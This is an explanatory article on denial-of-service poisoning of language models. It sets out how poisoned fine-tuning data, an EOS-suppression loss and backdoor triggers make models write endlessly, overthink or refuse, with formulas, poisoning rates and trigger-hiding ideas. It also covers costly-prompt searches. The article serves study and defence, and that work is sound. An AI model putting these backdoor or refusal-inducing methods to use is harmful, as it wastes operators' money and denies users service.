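# Denial-of-service poisoning attacks on large language models

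## What is a denial-of-service poisoning attack?

A denial-of-service poisoning attack tries to make a large language model useless to the people who rely on it by planting text that the model will learn from or read. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. If the attack works, the model may write until something cuts it off, reason far too long before answering, produce gibberish or refuse harmless requests. An agent, which is a model that operates software tools in a loop, may repeat the same step without making progress.

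All of these failures damage availability, which is a system's ability to give users a usable answer in reasonable time and at reasonable cost. A classic denial-of-service attack floods a server with traffic. Poisoning doesn't need heavy traffic, because the fault is in the model or the text it reads, and an ordinary request can trigger it. Training-data poisoning alters the model itself, by planting examples in the data it learns from in order to change its behaviour. Context poisoning plants text in what a model reads while working, such as retrieved documents, web pages or tool output. It doesn't alter the model, and the effect lasts only as long as the planted text keeps reaching the model.

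### How a model writes, and when it stops

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The vocabulary includes a special end-of-sequence token (EOS), which the model picks to end its output. Generation continues until the model picks EOS or reaches the output cap, the limit a service sets on the number of tokens in one response.

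Longer answers take more time and money to generate because the model does more computing for each token it adds. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang et al., 2025), a study of prompts that keep models writing, describes two stages. In the prefill stage, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores intermediate results in a cache. In the decode stage, it runs the full network once for each new token, so an answer twice as long takes roughly twice the computing. The cache also grows with every token and occupies memory on the graphics processor until the answer ends. Reasoning models add to the time and cost because they also generate reasoning tokens while working towards an answer. These tokens go through the same decode stage, whether or not the user sees them.

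An illustrative calculation gives a feel for the scale. Suppose a normal answer takes 500 tokens and an attacked one 16,384. (The figures are close to a real measurement: Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models*, moved a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 from an average of 488.9 tokens to its cap of 16,384 on one type of request.) If a share p of requests is under attack, total output relative to normal is

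1 + p × (16,384 / 500 − 1), or about 1 + 31.8p.

When 1% of requests are attacked, load rises by about 32%, and those requests use a quarter of all output tokens. At 5%, load is about 2.6 times normal. Whether anyone notices depends on spare capacity. With a 32% increase, a service running at 60% of its limit rises to 79%, but one running at 80% exceeds its limit, and the queue grows for everybody. Lowering the output cap to 4,096 tokens would limit the increase from attacks on 5% of requests to 36%, but it would also cut off legitimate long answers. The calculation counts only output tokens, and it ignores the resources needed to read prompts and the somewhat greater resources needed to generate late tokens in a long answer.

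Refusals are short and take little compute, so this arithmetic does not apply to them. A model that refuses every question costs its operator less to run than one that answers normally, but users still cannot get answers from it.

### Who can plant text, and where

Pre-training is the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers gather much of that text from the public web. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) say this practice exposes models to poisoning. Anyone who can publish or edit a web page has some chance of getting text into the training data, but does not know whether a developer will collect the page or filter it out.

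Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers combine it with preference training to turn a pre-trained model into an assistant, a process called post-training. Companies also fine-tune finished models for their own purposes. Each example carries more weight in a small dataset, so the people who supply the examples are possible attackers. A data contributor is an attacker who can supply training examples but doesn't control the training method or the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Gao and colleagues consider a data contributor who uploads a dataset to a commercial fine-tuning service and then offers the resulting model to the public.

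An attacker who trains a model and releases its weights for others to run has far more options, because they control the data, the training method and the finished model. The victim is whoever downloads the model.

The last way in is the context, which is everything the model receives before it answers: the developer's instructions, the user's question and any material the system has fetched. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents from a database and adds them to the prompt to help answer a question. Vassilev and colleagues point out that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can write instructions into the data. They compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old way of smuggling commands into a database through a web form. The attacker needs no access to training and may need only permission to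 edit a wiki page that the system retrieves.

Attackers who tamper with training usually want the model to pass its tests, so they use a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or string, called the trigger. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in OWASP's widely used list of risks, warns that backdoors are hard to find by testing because the model behaves normally without the trigger. However, the attack works only if the trigger also appears in live use. The attacker can type it, hide it in a document that the model will read, or choose a phrase that ordinary users type anyway. Choosing such a phrase spreads the damage furthest but also makes early discovery more likely.

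The table describes what an attacker would plant for each combination of entry point and effect. A combination's inclusion doesn't mean that it has been shown to work. Gao and colleagues demonstrated endless output through both fine-tuning data and published weights. They also demonstrated stalled agents in a setting where the attacker controls both the training method and the data.

| Entry point | Endless output | Overlong reasoning | Gibberish | Refusal | Stalled agent |
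|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Web text that runs on after a trigger | Web text with padded, circling solutions after a trigger | Web text that turns to nonsense after a trigger | Web text that pairs a trigger with refusals | Published logs in which a trigger precedes repeated actions |
| Fine-tuning data | Examples with answers as long as the output cap | Examples with needlessly long reasoning | Examples with nonsense answers | Harmless questions paired with refusals | Examples in which an agent repeats a tool call |
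| Published weights | Training that suppresses EOS after a trigger | Training that rewards long reasoning after a trigger | Training towards random tokens after a trigger | Training towards refusal after a trigger | Training towards repeated actions after a trigger |
| Context | A retrieved page that asks for an endless list | A hard puzzle hidden in a retrieved page | A planted instruction to answer in nonsense | A document that leads the system to decline | Tool output that asks for the same call again |

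### Availability, integrity and confidentiality

Security specialists classify attacks by the attacker's goal, which matters here because the same poisoned dataset can serve different goals. In the NIST taxonomy, an attack on availability disrupts other people's "timely and consistent access" to a system's outputs or functions. An attack on integrity makes the system misperform in a way that suits the attacker, for instance by recommending a particular product. An attack on confidentiality, which Vassilev and colleagues classify under privacy, extracts restricted information, such as training data, weights or the contents of a RAG database. For generative models, they add a separate goal, misuse, in which the attacker wants to bypass the system owner's restrictions.

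NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, so it lists data poisoning under both availability and integrity. OWASP's 2025 entry on poisoning classified it as an integrity attack because tampered data impairs a model's ability to make accurate predictions. NIST's scheme is more useful for the attacks discussed here, since an attacker who wants a model to generate text until it reaches the output cap doesn't care what the text says. However, NIST's index lists backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy but not availability, although a backdoor that triggers endless output clearly belongs under availability. The omission may be an oversight, as NIST's publication record for the taxonomy reported in June 2025 an error on the page where that part of the index begins. Selective refusal is hard to classify under any scheme. For example, a blocker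 document planted in a RAG database to make the system decline a chosen question both withholds a service and skews what users learn.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, lists poisoning and excessive consumption as separate risks. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its ten main risks for language-model applications on 3 August. According to the security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), "Data and Model Poisoning" now ranks fifth and "Unbounded Consumption" sixth, up from tenth. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from the previous edition, defined the latter as a failure to stop excessive and uncontrolled use of a model. The consequences it listed include denial of service and "denial of wallet", in which the attacker runs up the victim's bill on a pay-per-use service. Invicti reports that the new edition emphasizes cost asymmetry, in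 which an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger very expensive computation, and that reasoning models widen the gap. A poisoning attack that produces endless output therefore involves both risks, since its method falls under the fifth and its harm under the sixth. Attacks that produce gibberish or refusals fit the sixth poorly, because they need not consume extra resources.

### Costly prompts, the older relative

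An attacker can waste a model's time without poisoning it by sending a prompt that takes a lot of computation to answer. This method is simpler than poisoning, and researchers studied it first. In a paper that circulated in 2020 and appeared at a security conference in 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs that make a model use a lot of energy and time. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) explains that a network can need very different amounts of both to process two inputs of the same size. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) puts the original results at roughly a thirtyfold increase on language models whose internals the attacker could see. In a test without such access, one input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

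Finding sponge examples was slow. Attackers without access to a model's internals typically used genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine inputs over many rounds. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that the search gets slower as it succeeds, because the target takes longer to respond to each input. Li and colleagues argue that sponge techniques aimed at older translation-style networks fail against the decoder-only design of modern assistants.

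Researchers soon moved from crafting inputs that require a lot of computation to poisoning training. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker who controls a few of a model's training updates can raise its energy use and delay on every input, without a trigger. The attack targeted the savings that specialised chips achieve on neural networks, and it removed almost all of them. The work did not involve chat assistants.

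ThinkTrap, which Li and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, is an attack that uses only prompts. The attacker sees only the text that a service returns. A search algorithm proposes a short list of numbers, which a fixed random projection expands into the kind of vectors that models use to represent tokens. The nearest real tokens in a public model's vocabulary become a 20-token prompt. The attacker sends the prompt, counts the tokens in the answer, and feeds that count back to the search algorithm, which looks for prompts that produce longer answers. In trials in mid-2025 on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, the search found prompts that produced answers of more than 4,000 tokens. It used between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens per model, which cost about 2 cents on DeepSeek R1 and 44 cents on an OpenAI model.

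Li and colleagues measured the paper's most quoted result, a fall in throughput to 1% of normal, in stress tests on their own university's machines. They sent commercial services only a limited number of trial queries, so the result does not show that those services collapsed, although the abstract can give that impression. On one small server with four consumer graphics cards, ten prompts a minute exhausted the memory after about eighty prompts. A cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and only a cap of 128 kept the service steady, probably in large part because the hardware was weak. It would take far more than ten such prompts a minute to noticeably affect a large provider with thousands of processors.

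The main practical difference from poisoning is that a ThinkTrap attacker must keep sending prompts, from accounts that a provider can limit, bill or close. With a poisoned model or document, innocent users' requests can trigger the attack, so limiting each user's requests does little to stop it. This difference is smaller for some published poisoning attacks. In the data-contributor scenario of Gao and colleagues, the attacker still sends the resource-heavy request, and the poison only removes the model's tendency to stop early.

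ThinkTrap reports a side result that bears directly on poisoning. Li and colleagues took prompts built for a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's data and tested them on other models. Answers from other Llama models stayed under 800 tokens, but answers from models in different families that shared the DeepSeek fine-tuning data frequently ran past 4,096. Li and colleagues infer that the weakness probably enters during fine-tuning rather than pre-training. This inference is tentative because the prompts came from a single source model, but it suggests that fine-tuning examples, which a data contributor can write, influence when a model emits EOS.

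## How can one fine-tuning example make a model write until it is cut off?

Fine-tuning examples teach a model how long to write as well as what to write. In October 2024, Gao and colleagues used this to build an attack they named P-DoS (poisoning-based denial of service). In its simplest form, one long, repetitive example in a small dataset makes the model write up to its output cap whenever someone asks it to repeat something. A stronger form works with almost any question that contains a trigger, but the attacker must also control the training method.

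### Why plain requests fell short

Gao and colleagues first tried asking for long output without poisoning the model. They wrote 25 requests that told a model to repeat a phrase, extend a recursive pattern, count, write a long article or reproduce source code. They used each request with five target lengths between 1,000 and 16,000, which gave 125 prompts. Seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama 2, averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens per answer, although their output limits ranged from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

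They used plain language because earlier attacks relied on misspellings or strings of nonsense, which are hard to speak to a voice-controlled robot. Jonas Geiping and colleagues, in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), had optimised a 64-token string that lengthened Llama 2 chat's average answer from 128 tokens to 6,019. If plain requests couldn't match that, an attacker with only a voice interface would need another method, and Gao and colleagues proposed poisoning.

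They attribute the short answers to the length of the longest examples that a model saw in fine-tuning. The best evidence for this comes from *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned one base model, GLM-4-9B, three times on about 180,000 chat examples, leaving out answers longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. The longest answers from the resulting models were roughly 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. Only 0.1% of the original examples had answers longer than 2,000 words. When Bai and colleagues added 6,000 examples with answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words, models wrote more than 10,000 words at a time.

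The measurements of Gao and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 counted until it hit its cap of 4,096 tokens at four of the five requested lengths, and Llama 2 averaged more than 3,000 tokens on counting. GPT-4o wrote about 1,200 tokens when asked for an article but usually about 50 when asked to count, and GPT-4 gave about 10 when told to repeat a phrase. A model that can write 1,200 tokens has not reached its limit at 50, so these short answers look like refusals or shortcuts, and an average that includes them doesn't measure the maximum length. Bai and colleagues also found that average length fell once they asked for more than 10,000 words, because more models refused. Answers probably stay short both because fine-tuning has shown the model few long ones and because it has taught the model to decline pointless work, and poisoning could act on either cause.

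### One poisoned example in ten

The data-contributor attack used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, which requires at least ten examples. Gao and colleagues supplied nine ordinary examples and one poisoned one. The poisoned example paired a request for repetition with an answer long enough to reach GPT-4o's output limit of 16,384 tokens. Training made five passes over this dataset and cost less than a dollar.

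They then sent the model 100 requests to repeat a symbol, varying the symbol and the number of repetitions. GPT-4o's answers averaged 488.9 tokens after fine-tuning on ten ordinary examples and exactly 16,384 after poisoning, so every answer ran to the cap. GPT-4o mini's average rose from 584.2 tokens to the same figure. Testing GPT-4o on ordinary questions would not have revealed the poisoning. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave both versions 9.4 out of 10 on the standard WizardLM questions and 9.3 on MT-Bench, and their answers were about equally long.

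The poisoned example was one of ten in the dataset, but it contained most of the tokens. If the nine clean answers were about as long as GPT-4o's usual answers, some 320 tokens each, the poisoned one supplied about 85% of all the answer text. All the experiments with this attack used datasets of ten examples, so they do not show that one such example would have any effect among thousands.

The choice of test requests also makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. They asked for between 13,386 and 16,833 repetitions, mostly of single characters. At about one token per repetition, a correct answer would take more than 13,000 tokens. Much of the increase from 488.9 tokens therefore comes from the poisoned model following requests that the clean model had cut short. Some of the increase is real overrun, since Gao and colleagues found that the poisoned model repeated the requested symbol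 or phrase but ignored the number and kept writing until it reached the cap. However, the reported average covers only very large numbers, so it doesn't measure overrun on a request for ten repetitions, which is the case that would trouble ordinary users.

Other kinds of poisoned example did much worse. Gao and colleagues tried them on GPT-4o mini, again with one in ten:

| Format of the poisoned example | Result on requests of the same kind |
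|---|---|
| Repetition | Always reached 16,384 tokens, even with new symbols and numbers |
| Counting | Reached 16,384 with the exact request from training, but sometimes fell short when the number changed |
| Long article | 1,432.7 tokens on average |
| Recursive pattern | 395.5 tokens on average |
| Source code | 157.3 tokens on average |

The last three averages come from tests that reused the instructions from fine-tuning, which is the easiest case for the attacker. Recursive patterns also reached the cap with three or five poisoned examples in ten, but articles and source code never reached it.

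This complicates the original explanation. If the longest fine-tuning example set a general limit on length, one very long article should have produced longer articles. In another test on GPT-4o, Gao and colleagues lengthened the repetitive example step by step. Answers to repetition requests grew with it, but answers to the other four kinds of request did not. They reasonably present this as a sign of stealth, but it also means that the model did not learn a new general length. It seems to have learned a narrower behavior, which is to carry out requests for repetition and keep going. A regular pattern is easy to continue because the existing text determines what comes next. An article needs new material in every paragraph, and Bai and colleagues used thousands of examples to teach that.

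With this narrowness, the attacker still has to send the requests that produce very long outputs, because hardly anyone else asks a chatbot to repeat a letter thousands of times. It is also unclear whether attackers could realistically use a commercial fine-tuning service to reach other people's users.

### Training a model not to stop

A model publisher can do without the odd request. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions with answers, after poisoning 1% of it (about 520 examples). They added a short, ordinary-looking phrase to the question in each poisoned example as a trigger, and compared several ways of making the trigger produce endless text.

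The simplest method was to delete EOS from the end of the poisoned answers. This had almost no effect on the three Llama models, probably because it only removes an example of stopping without training the model to keep writing, and the other 99% of the data still trains it to stop. On Mistral 7B, the same deletion lengthened triggered answers from about 125 tokens to 2,843, so models evidently differ in how strongly they have learned to stop.

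Gao and colleagues got better results by deleting EOS and also replacing the answer with the beginning of a pattern that has no natural end, which they call a continual sequence format. They used repetition, recursion and counting. The model learns to start the pattern in response to the trigger, and the pattern then determines each next token. The poisoned answers could be very short, because extra length made no difference beyond about 5 tokens for repetition, or 20 for recursion or counting. An attacker who used this method would leave no suspiciously long answers in the dataset.

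The most powerful method changes the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. For a poisoned answer of K tokens, let p₁ to p_K be the probabilities that the model assigns to EOS at each position. The EOS suppression loss is their average logarithm:

L₁ = (1/K) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_K)

The full loss on a poisoned example is

L_DoS = λL₁ + L₂

where L₂ is the ordinary next-token loss and λ sets the weight of the suppression term. Clean examples use L₂ alone.

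Minimising L₁ makes the model less likely to produce EOS. Suppose the answer is complete and the model gives EOS a probability of 0.5. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69. Reducing the probability to 0.001 lowers the logarithm to −6.91, so training pushes the probability down. At the end of a normal answer, ordinary fine-tuning uses the loss −log p, which is 6.91 when the probability of EOS is 0.001 and only 0.69 when it is 0.5, so it teaches the model to stop there. L₁ flips the sign of this loss. It applies at every position because nobody can predict where the model would otherwise have ended its answer.

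The stopping probability must become very small for an answer to reach the 16,384-token cap. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has the same probability q of stopping at every token, so its answers average 1/q tokens. At q = 0.001, the average is 1,000 tokens, and practically no answers would reach the cap. For an even chance of reaching it, q has to fall to about 1 in 24,000. Real stopping probabilities are close to zero in the middle of a sentence and jump when an answer is complete, so L₁ mostly has to reduce those jumps. L₁ is well suited to this because the logarithm of the stopping probability p has no lower limit. The slope of log p with respect to the raw score behind p is 1 − p, so the downward push gets stronger as p shrinks.

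The table gives the average answer lengths, in tokens, that Gao and colleagues measured on WizardLM questions with the trigger attached. The maximum length was 16,384 tokens.

| Model | No poisoning | EOS deleted | Deleted, with repetition | Deleted, with recursion | Deleted, with counting | Suppression loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 135 | 135 | 4,485 | 4,533 | 3,913 | 16,384 |
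| Llama 2 13B | 117 | 107 | 4,276 | 3,024 | 4,383 | 13,658 |
| Llama 3 8B | 153 | 152 | 8,349 | 5,080 | 5,172 | 15,566 |
| Mistral 7B | 125 | 2,843 | 9,636 | 8,500 | 9,247 | 16,384 |

Without the trigger, the models trained with the suppression loss behaved almost normally. Their answers stayed between about 80 and 165 tokens, and the judge's scores changed by no more than 0.2 points out of 10.

Gao and colleagues then tested the method on Llama 2 7B with parts of it removed. Without L₁, the suppression term, triggered answers fell back to 135 tokens, so this term accounts for nearly all of the extra length. Without L₂, the ordinary loss, triggered answers still reached the length cap, but answers to clean WizardLM questions doubled to 269 tokens and scored slightly lower, so L₂ evidently helps confine the damage to triggered prompts.

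Leaving EOS in the poisoned training answers shortened the triggered outputs only slightly, to about 14,800 tokens. The formula suggests why. If L₁ and L₂ average over the same tokens and λ is 1, then at the final position L₂ contributes −log p and L₁ contributes +log p, where p is the probability of EOS, and the two cancel. The model then gets no training to stop at that position, and the suppression it learns at all the other positions carries over.

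The attack's effect rises abruptly as the weight λ increases. At 0.001 the attack had no effect, with triggered answers of 130 tokens. At 0.01 triggered answers averaged 13,580 tokens, and at 0.1 and 1 they always reached the cap.

With the suppression loss, poisoning 0.1% of the dataset, or about 52 examples, was enough to make the model reach the cap every time. Raising the share to 10% did not make the attack more effective, and it made clean answers almost three times as long, which a buyer might notice. With the ordinary loss, poisoning 0.1% produced answers of almost 3,900 tokens when the examples used repetition, but only 539 when they used counting. Moving the trigger to the start of the question, or replacing it with a meaningless string of letters, changed little.

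These tests used small models from 2023 and 2024. *PD³F* (2025) included P-DoS among its test attacks on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. It found that checks on the incoming prompt mostly missed the attack, while a check on the output caught it every time. Gao and colleagues also used triggers to make tool-using agents hang.

The idea behind the loss was a few months older. Gao and others had already used a "delayed EOS loss" to craft inputs that make a model over-generate, according to *Inducing Overthink* (2026). Those inputs included images that, by a later count, lengthened the output of vision models about eightfold. P-DoS used the same idea to change the model's weights instead of its input.

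### Do attackers need the poison?

The case for the one-example attack assumes that plain requests fail to get long output. The 2024 measurements already made that assumption doubtful, and later evidence mostly points against it. *WritingBench* (2025), a test of writing tasks, partly supports the assumption, because it found that most models still produced about 3,000 tokens at most, with Qwen-Max and the LongWriter model as exceptions. But its tasks were not designed to waste resources.

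Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026), in *BenchOverflow*, set out to provoke long answers. All three work at DeepKeep, a security company that may have an interest in finding problems, but others can inspect their method. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, with nine kinds of plain-text request and capped answers at 5,000 tokens. Answers often reached the cap when the request simply named an enormous length or called for many tokens per item, such as writing thousands of numbers out in words. Answers to ordinary questions seldom reached it.

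GPT-5 declined 10% of the requests that named an enormous length, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 59%, and a small Qwen model declined 82%. Some refusals were still long, because several models apologised and then wrote thousands of tokens. The test capped answers at 5,000 tokens, so it cannot show whether they would have reached 16,384. GPT-5's token counts came from OpenAI's own reporting and may include reasoning tokens that the user never sees.

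*NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026) began with a set of harmless-looking, human-written instructions for impractical or meaningless tasks, and used several cooperating models to expand it. These instructions consistently made a wide range of proprietary and open models generate too much text. Combining them with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, made the effect stronger. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks often don't need the odd strings that earlier work used to delay EOS. A person could also speak such instructions aloud, which removes much of the reason Gao and colleagues gave for poisoning.

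Automated searches for prompts that use excessive compute have also improved since 2024. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Crabs*, generated such prompts without access to the target's internals and, according to Feiglin and colleagues' summary, raised latency more than 250-fold. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, trained a small network to write opening words that keep a model writing. On Phi-3, a small open model, the average output was 2.7 times the length of the model's context window, and 46% of trials used the whole token budget without stopping. However, they gave the model raw text to complete, unlike a deployed assistant, which receives its input as a conversation.

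So an attacker who sends the requests personally gets little more from the one-example attack than from a well-chosen prompt. The poison is still reliable, since all 100 test requests reached the cap, and it removes the risk of a refusal. For some attackers that may be worth a dollar. The triggered attack adds more, because a published model with a backdoor can make the answer to somebody else's ordinary question run to 16,384 tokens, which none of these prompts can do.

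A very long output does not by itself deny service to other users. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that attacks based on very long outputs are largely ineffective against modern serving systems, because of optimisations in the software that runs the models. All the P-DoS results for chat models are token counts. They show that the model fails to stop, but the effect on other users depends on the system serving it. The financial cost is easier to predict. Gao and colleagues point out that providers had raised their output caps from 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5 to 16,384 for GPT-4o, and each increase raises the price of an answer that runs to the cap.

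### Older attacks on length and cost

P-DoS has two forerunners in attacks that poison training to make a model more expensive to run. The sponge poisoning of Cinà and colleagues, from 2022, worked on image classifiers. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping every multiplication by zero, and in a typical network a large share of the internal values, or activations, are zero. Cinà and colleagues trained networks to have as few zeros as possible while still classifying correctly, so that the chip had nothing to skip. Their training objective was

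minimise: (ordinary loss on all the data) − λ × (energy term on a small poisoned part)

The energy term is a smooth approximation of the number of non-zero activations. Earlier work rewarded large activation values instead, but that conflicts with the standard practice of keeping a network's weights small.

P-DoS uses the same construction, in which one term preserves normal behaviour, another increases computation, and λ balances them. Sponge poisoning increases the computation in each run of the network, while the EOS suppression loss makes the network run many more times. In both cases the attacker controls the training, and a victim who checks only accuracy or answer quality is unlikely to notice.

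RankPoison is closer to P-DoS in its target. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, attacked the preference training that follows fine-tuning. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. An attacker among the annotators cannot write new answers but can report false preferences. RankPoison chooses which ones to falsify in three steps:

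1. Find the pairs in which the preferred answer is the shorter one.
2. Keep those that a clean reward model scores almost equally, so that flipping the label does little harm to safety training.
3. From these, flip the pairs with the largest difference in length.

Flipping 5% of the labels lengthened the average answer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 63.1 tokens to 85.6, an increase of about 36%. The paper's headline figure, 73.1%, is the share of test questions on which the poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean one, not the increase in length. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. Skipping the second step lengthened answers further, to 116 tokens, but also raised the harmful share to 16.7%.

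A version that used a common word at the start of the question as a trigger also considerably lengthened answers to questions without it. Triggered answers rose from 65 tokens to 81, and untriggered ones from 62 to 71. The attack assumes that the attacker can see the entire preference dataset, here about 330,000 comparisons. Wang and colleagues attribute the attack's weakness partly to the fact that it influences the language model only through the reward model.

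An extra 22 tokens per answer would not make a service unavailable, but over millions of answers it would raise the operating cost, which was the stated motive. Gao and colleagues describe P-DoS as the first denial-of-service attack on language models through data poisoning. That is fair if denial of service means output that doesn't stop, since RankPoison came nowhere near that, but too strong if the term covers any poisoning meant to make a language model more expensive or less useful. RankPoison preceded P-DoS by eleven months, and the RankPoison paper already cites AutoPoison, a 2023 attack that used a small fraction of poisoned instruction data to make models refuse too often.

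## How can poisoning make a reasoning model think too long?

A user who gets 16,384 tokens of repeated text can see that something is wrong. An attack on a reasoning model can waste the same amount of computing less obviously, because the user often sees only the answer. If the attack lengthens the reasoning without changing the answer, the user gets a correct reply after a long wait, and accuracy checks don't detect the problem.

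Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) point out in *OVERTHINK* that providers charge the same rate for reasoning tokens as for the answer. OpenAI doesn't reveal the reasoning to companies that build on its models, partly because rivals could train their own models on it. Those companies therefore pay for text they can't inspect. If the reasoning uses up the token limit for a request, they still pay but get an empty reply. At the price Kumar and colleagues quote for o1-pro, an expensive OpenAI model, 10,000 unnecessary reasoning tokens cost $6. On GPT-5, they cost 10 cents.

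Unusually long reasoning is also weak evidence of an attack, because reasoning models often overthink easy questions without one. An attacker can worsen this overthinking through training or through the text a model reads.

### A trigger that works like a dial

In *BADREASONER*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (July 2025) described a backdoor with adjustable strength. The trigger is a word added to the question, and the number of times it appears, S, sets the amount of extra reasoning. To build the training samples, they took questions with correct worked solutions and added the trigger once or twice. They then had another model, DeepSeek-Chat, extend each solution with exactly S "refinement steps", passages that recheck the result or try another method. The final answer stayed the same.

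One test question asks how long two people need to finish a jigsaw puzzle. Without the trigger, the backdoored model solved it in 117 tokens. With one trigger, it also rechecked the pair's combined speed, which took 289 tokens, and with two, it then tried a different method, which took 368. It got the right answer each time.

The training set had 100 samples with one trigger, 100 with two and 100 clean ones, which taught the model to reason normally when the trigger was absent. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned five open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on this set. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the 300 original solutions. They then used 100 questions from each of three test sets: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and CoT-Flan (mixed reasoning). These are the average output lengths and accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1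 model:

| Test set | Clean, one trigger | Backdoored, one trigger | Clean, two triggers | Backdoored, two triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 129 tokens, 59% | 315 tokens, 76% | 130 tokens, 61% | 458 tokens, 80% |
| MATH-500 | 237 tokens, 32% | 704 tokens, 61% | 266 tokens, 28% | 859 tokens, 64% |
| CoT-Flan | 49 tokens, 63% | 217 tokens, 66% | 50 tokens, 59% | 276 tokens, 68% |

Across all five models, output was roughly 2 to 4 times as long as the clean model's with one trigger and 3 to 5 times as long with two. The ratios were sometimes slightly higher on CoT-Flan because its clean answers were so short. Accuracy fell in only three of the thirty comparisons, by at most 3 points, and on MATH-500 it rose by 20 to 36 points.

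Yi and colleagues attribute the better scores to longer reasoning, which is probably right, but it also suggests that their clean models were reasoning too little. Most of the worked solutions were under 500 tokens, so fine-tuning on them probably taught the models to be brief. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that an untampered DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 921 tokens on GSM8K questions, twice as many as the backdoored 7-billion-parameter model wrote with two triggers. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but much of BadReasoner's extra reasoning may restore what the fine-tuning had removed.

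An increase from 130 tokens to 458 would hardly burden a service, but the attacker's control over the length is more interesting. When Yi and colleagues trained models on one, two and three repetitions, four repetitions lengthened the reasoning further, although the training data contained no examples with four. An attacker could use this control to stay just below the level that sets off an operator's alarms. Yi and colleagues did not test more than four repetitions, so it's unclear whether this method can make the reasoning long enough to burden a service.

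Yi and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes the model and later sends triggered requests to whoever runs it. But the attack doesn't require control of the training method, so a data contributor could try it too. In the main experiment, two-thirds of the samples were poisoned, which is a lot to slip into someone else's dataset. In another test, 20 poisoned samples for each strength, alongside 100 clean ones, were enough for two triggers to produce longer output than one.

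### Padding the start of the reasoning

*BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in November 2025, produced far longer reasoning. It assumes that the attacker contributes training data. The trigger is a request for careful work in rather bookish language. It looks harmless, but ordinary users rarely phrase the request that way, so the backdoor seldom activates by accident. Liu and colleagues also suggest hiding the trigger in a prompt template or plug-in that many companies install, so that users would send it without knowing.

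Each poisoned sample keeps the original reasoning and answer but puts a long passage in front of them. The passage sounds like mathematical deliberation and contributes no actual step. GPT-4o wrote it in three rounds:

1. It read samples of real reasoning and wrote eight candidate passages of a required minimum length. Because it tended to stop early, Liu and colleagues had it write each one in chunks.
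2. It scored the candidates, with 60% of the score for resemblance to the real reasoning and 40% for fluency.
3. It received the three best candidates with feedback and wrote new ones that combined their strengths.

Liu and colleagues used the highest-scoring passage as the padding. They set its minimum length at 20,000 or 40,000, but give the unit as words, characters and tokens in different places. Characters fit best, because their training samples could not exceed 16,384 tokens and 40,000 characters of English come to about 10,000 tokens.

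They fine-tuned six open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 500 samples, 150 of them poisoned. With the shorter padding, the trigger made reasoning 7 to 12 times as long on MATH-500 and 30 to 40 times as long on GSM8K. With the longer padding, reasoning was 11 to 18 times as long on MATH-500 and 51 to 64 times as long on GSM8K. On the 32-billion-parameter model, a clean response took about 300 tokens and 5 to 10 seconds, while a triggered one took about 10,000 tokens and 3 to 5 minutes. Energy use rose about 26-fold.

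A triggered response was therefore about as long as the padding. The model has probably learned to reproduce the passage, or something close to it, and then solve the problem as usual. If so, the ratios mostly reflect how much padding the attacker wrote and how short the normal reasoning is. That would explain why the easy GSM8K questions show the largest increases. It would also explain why 50 poisoned samples in 500 worked as well as 150 on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, since a model doesn't need many copies of a text to learn it.

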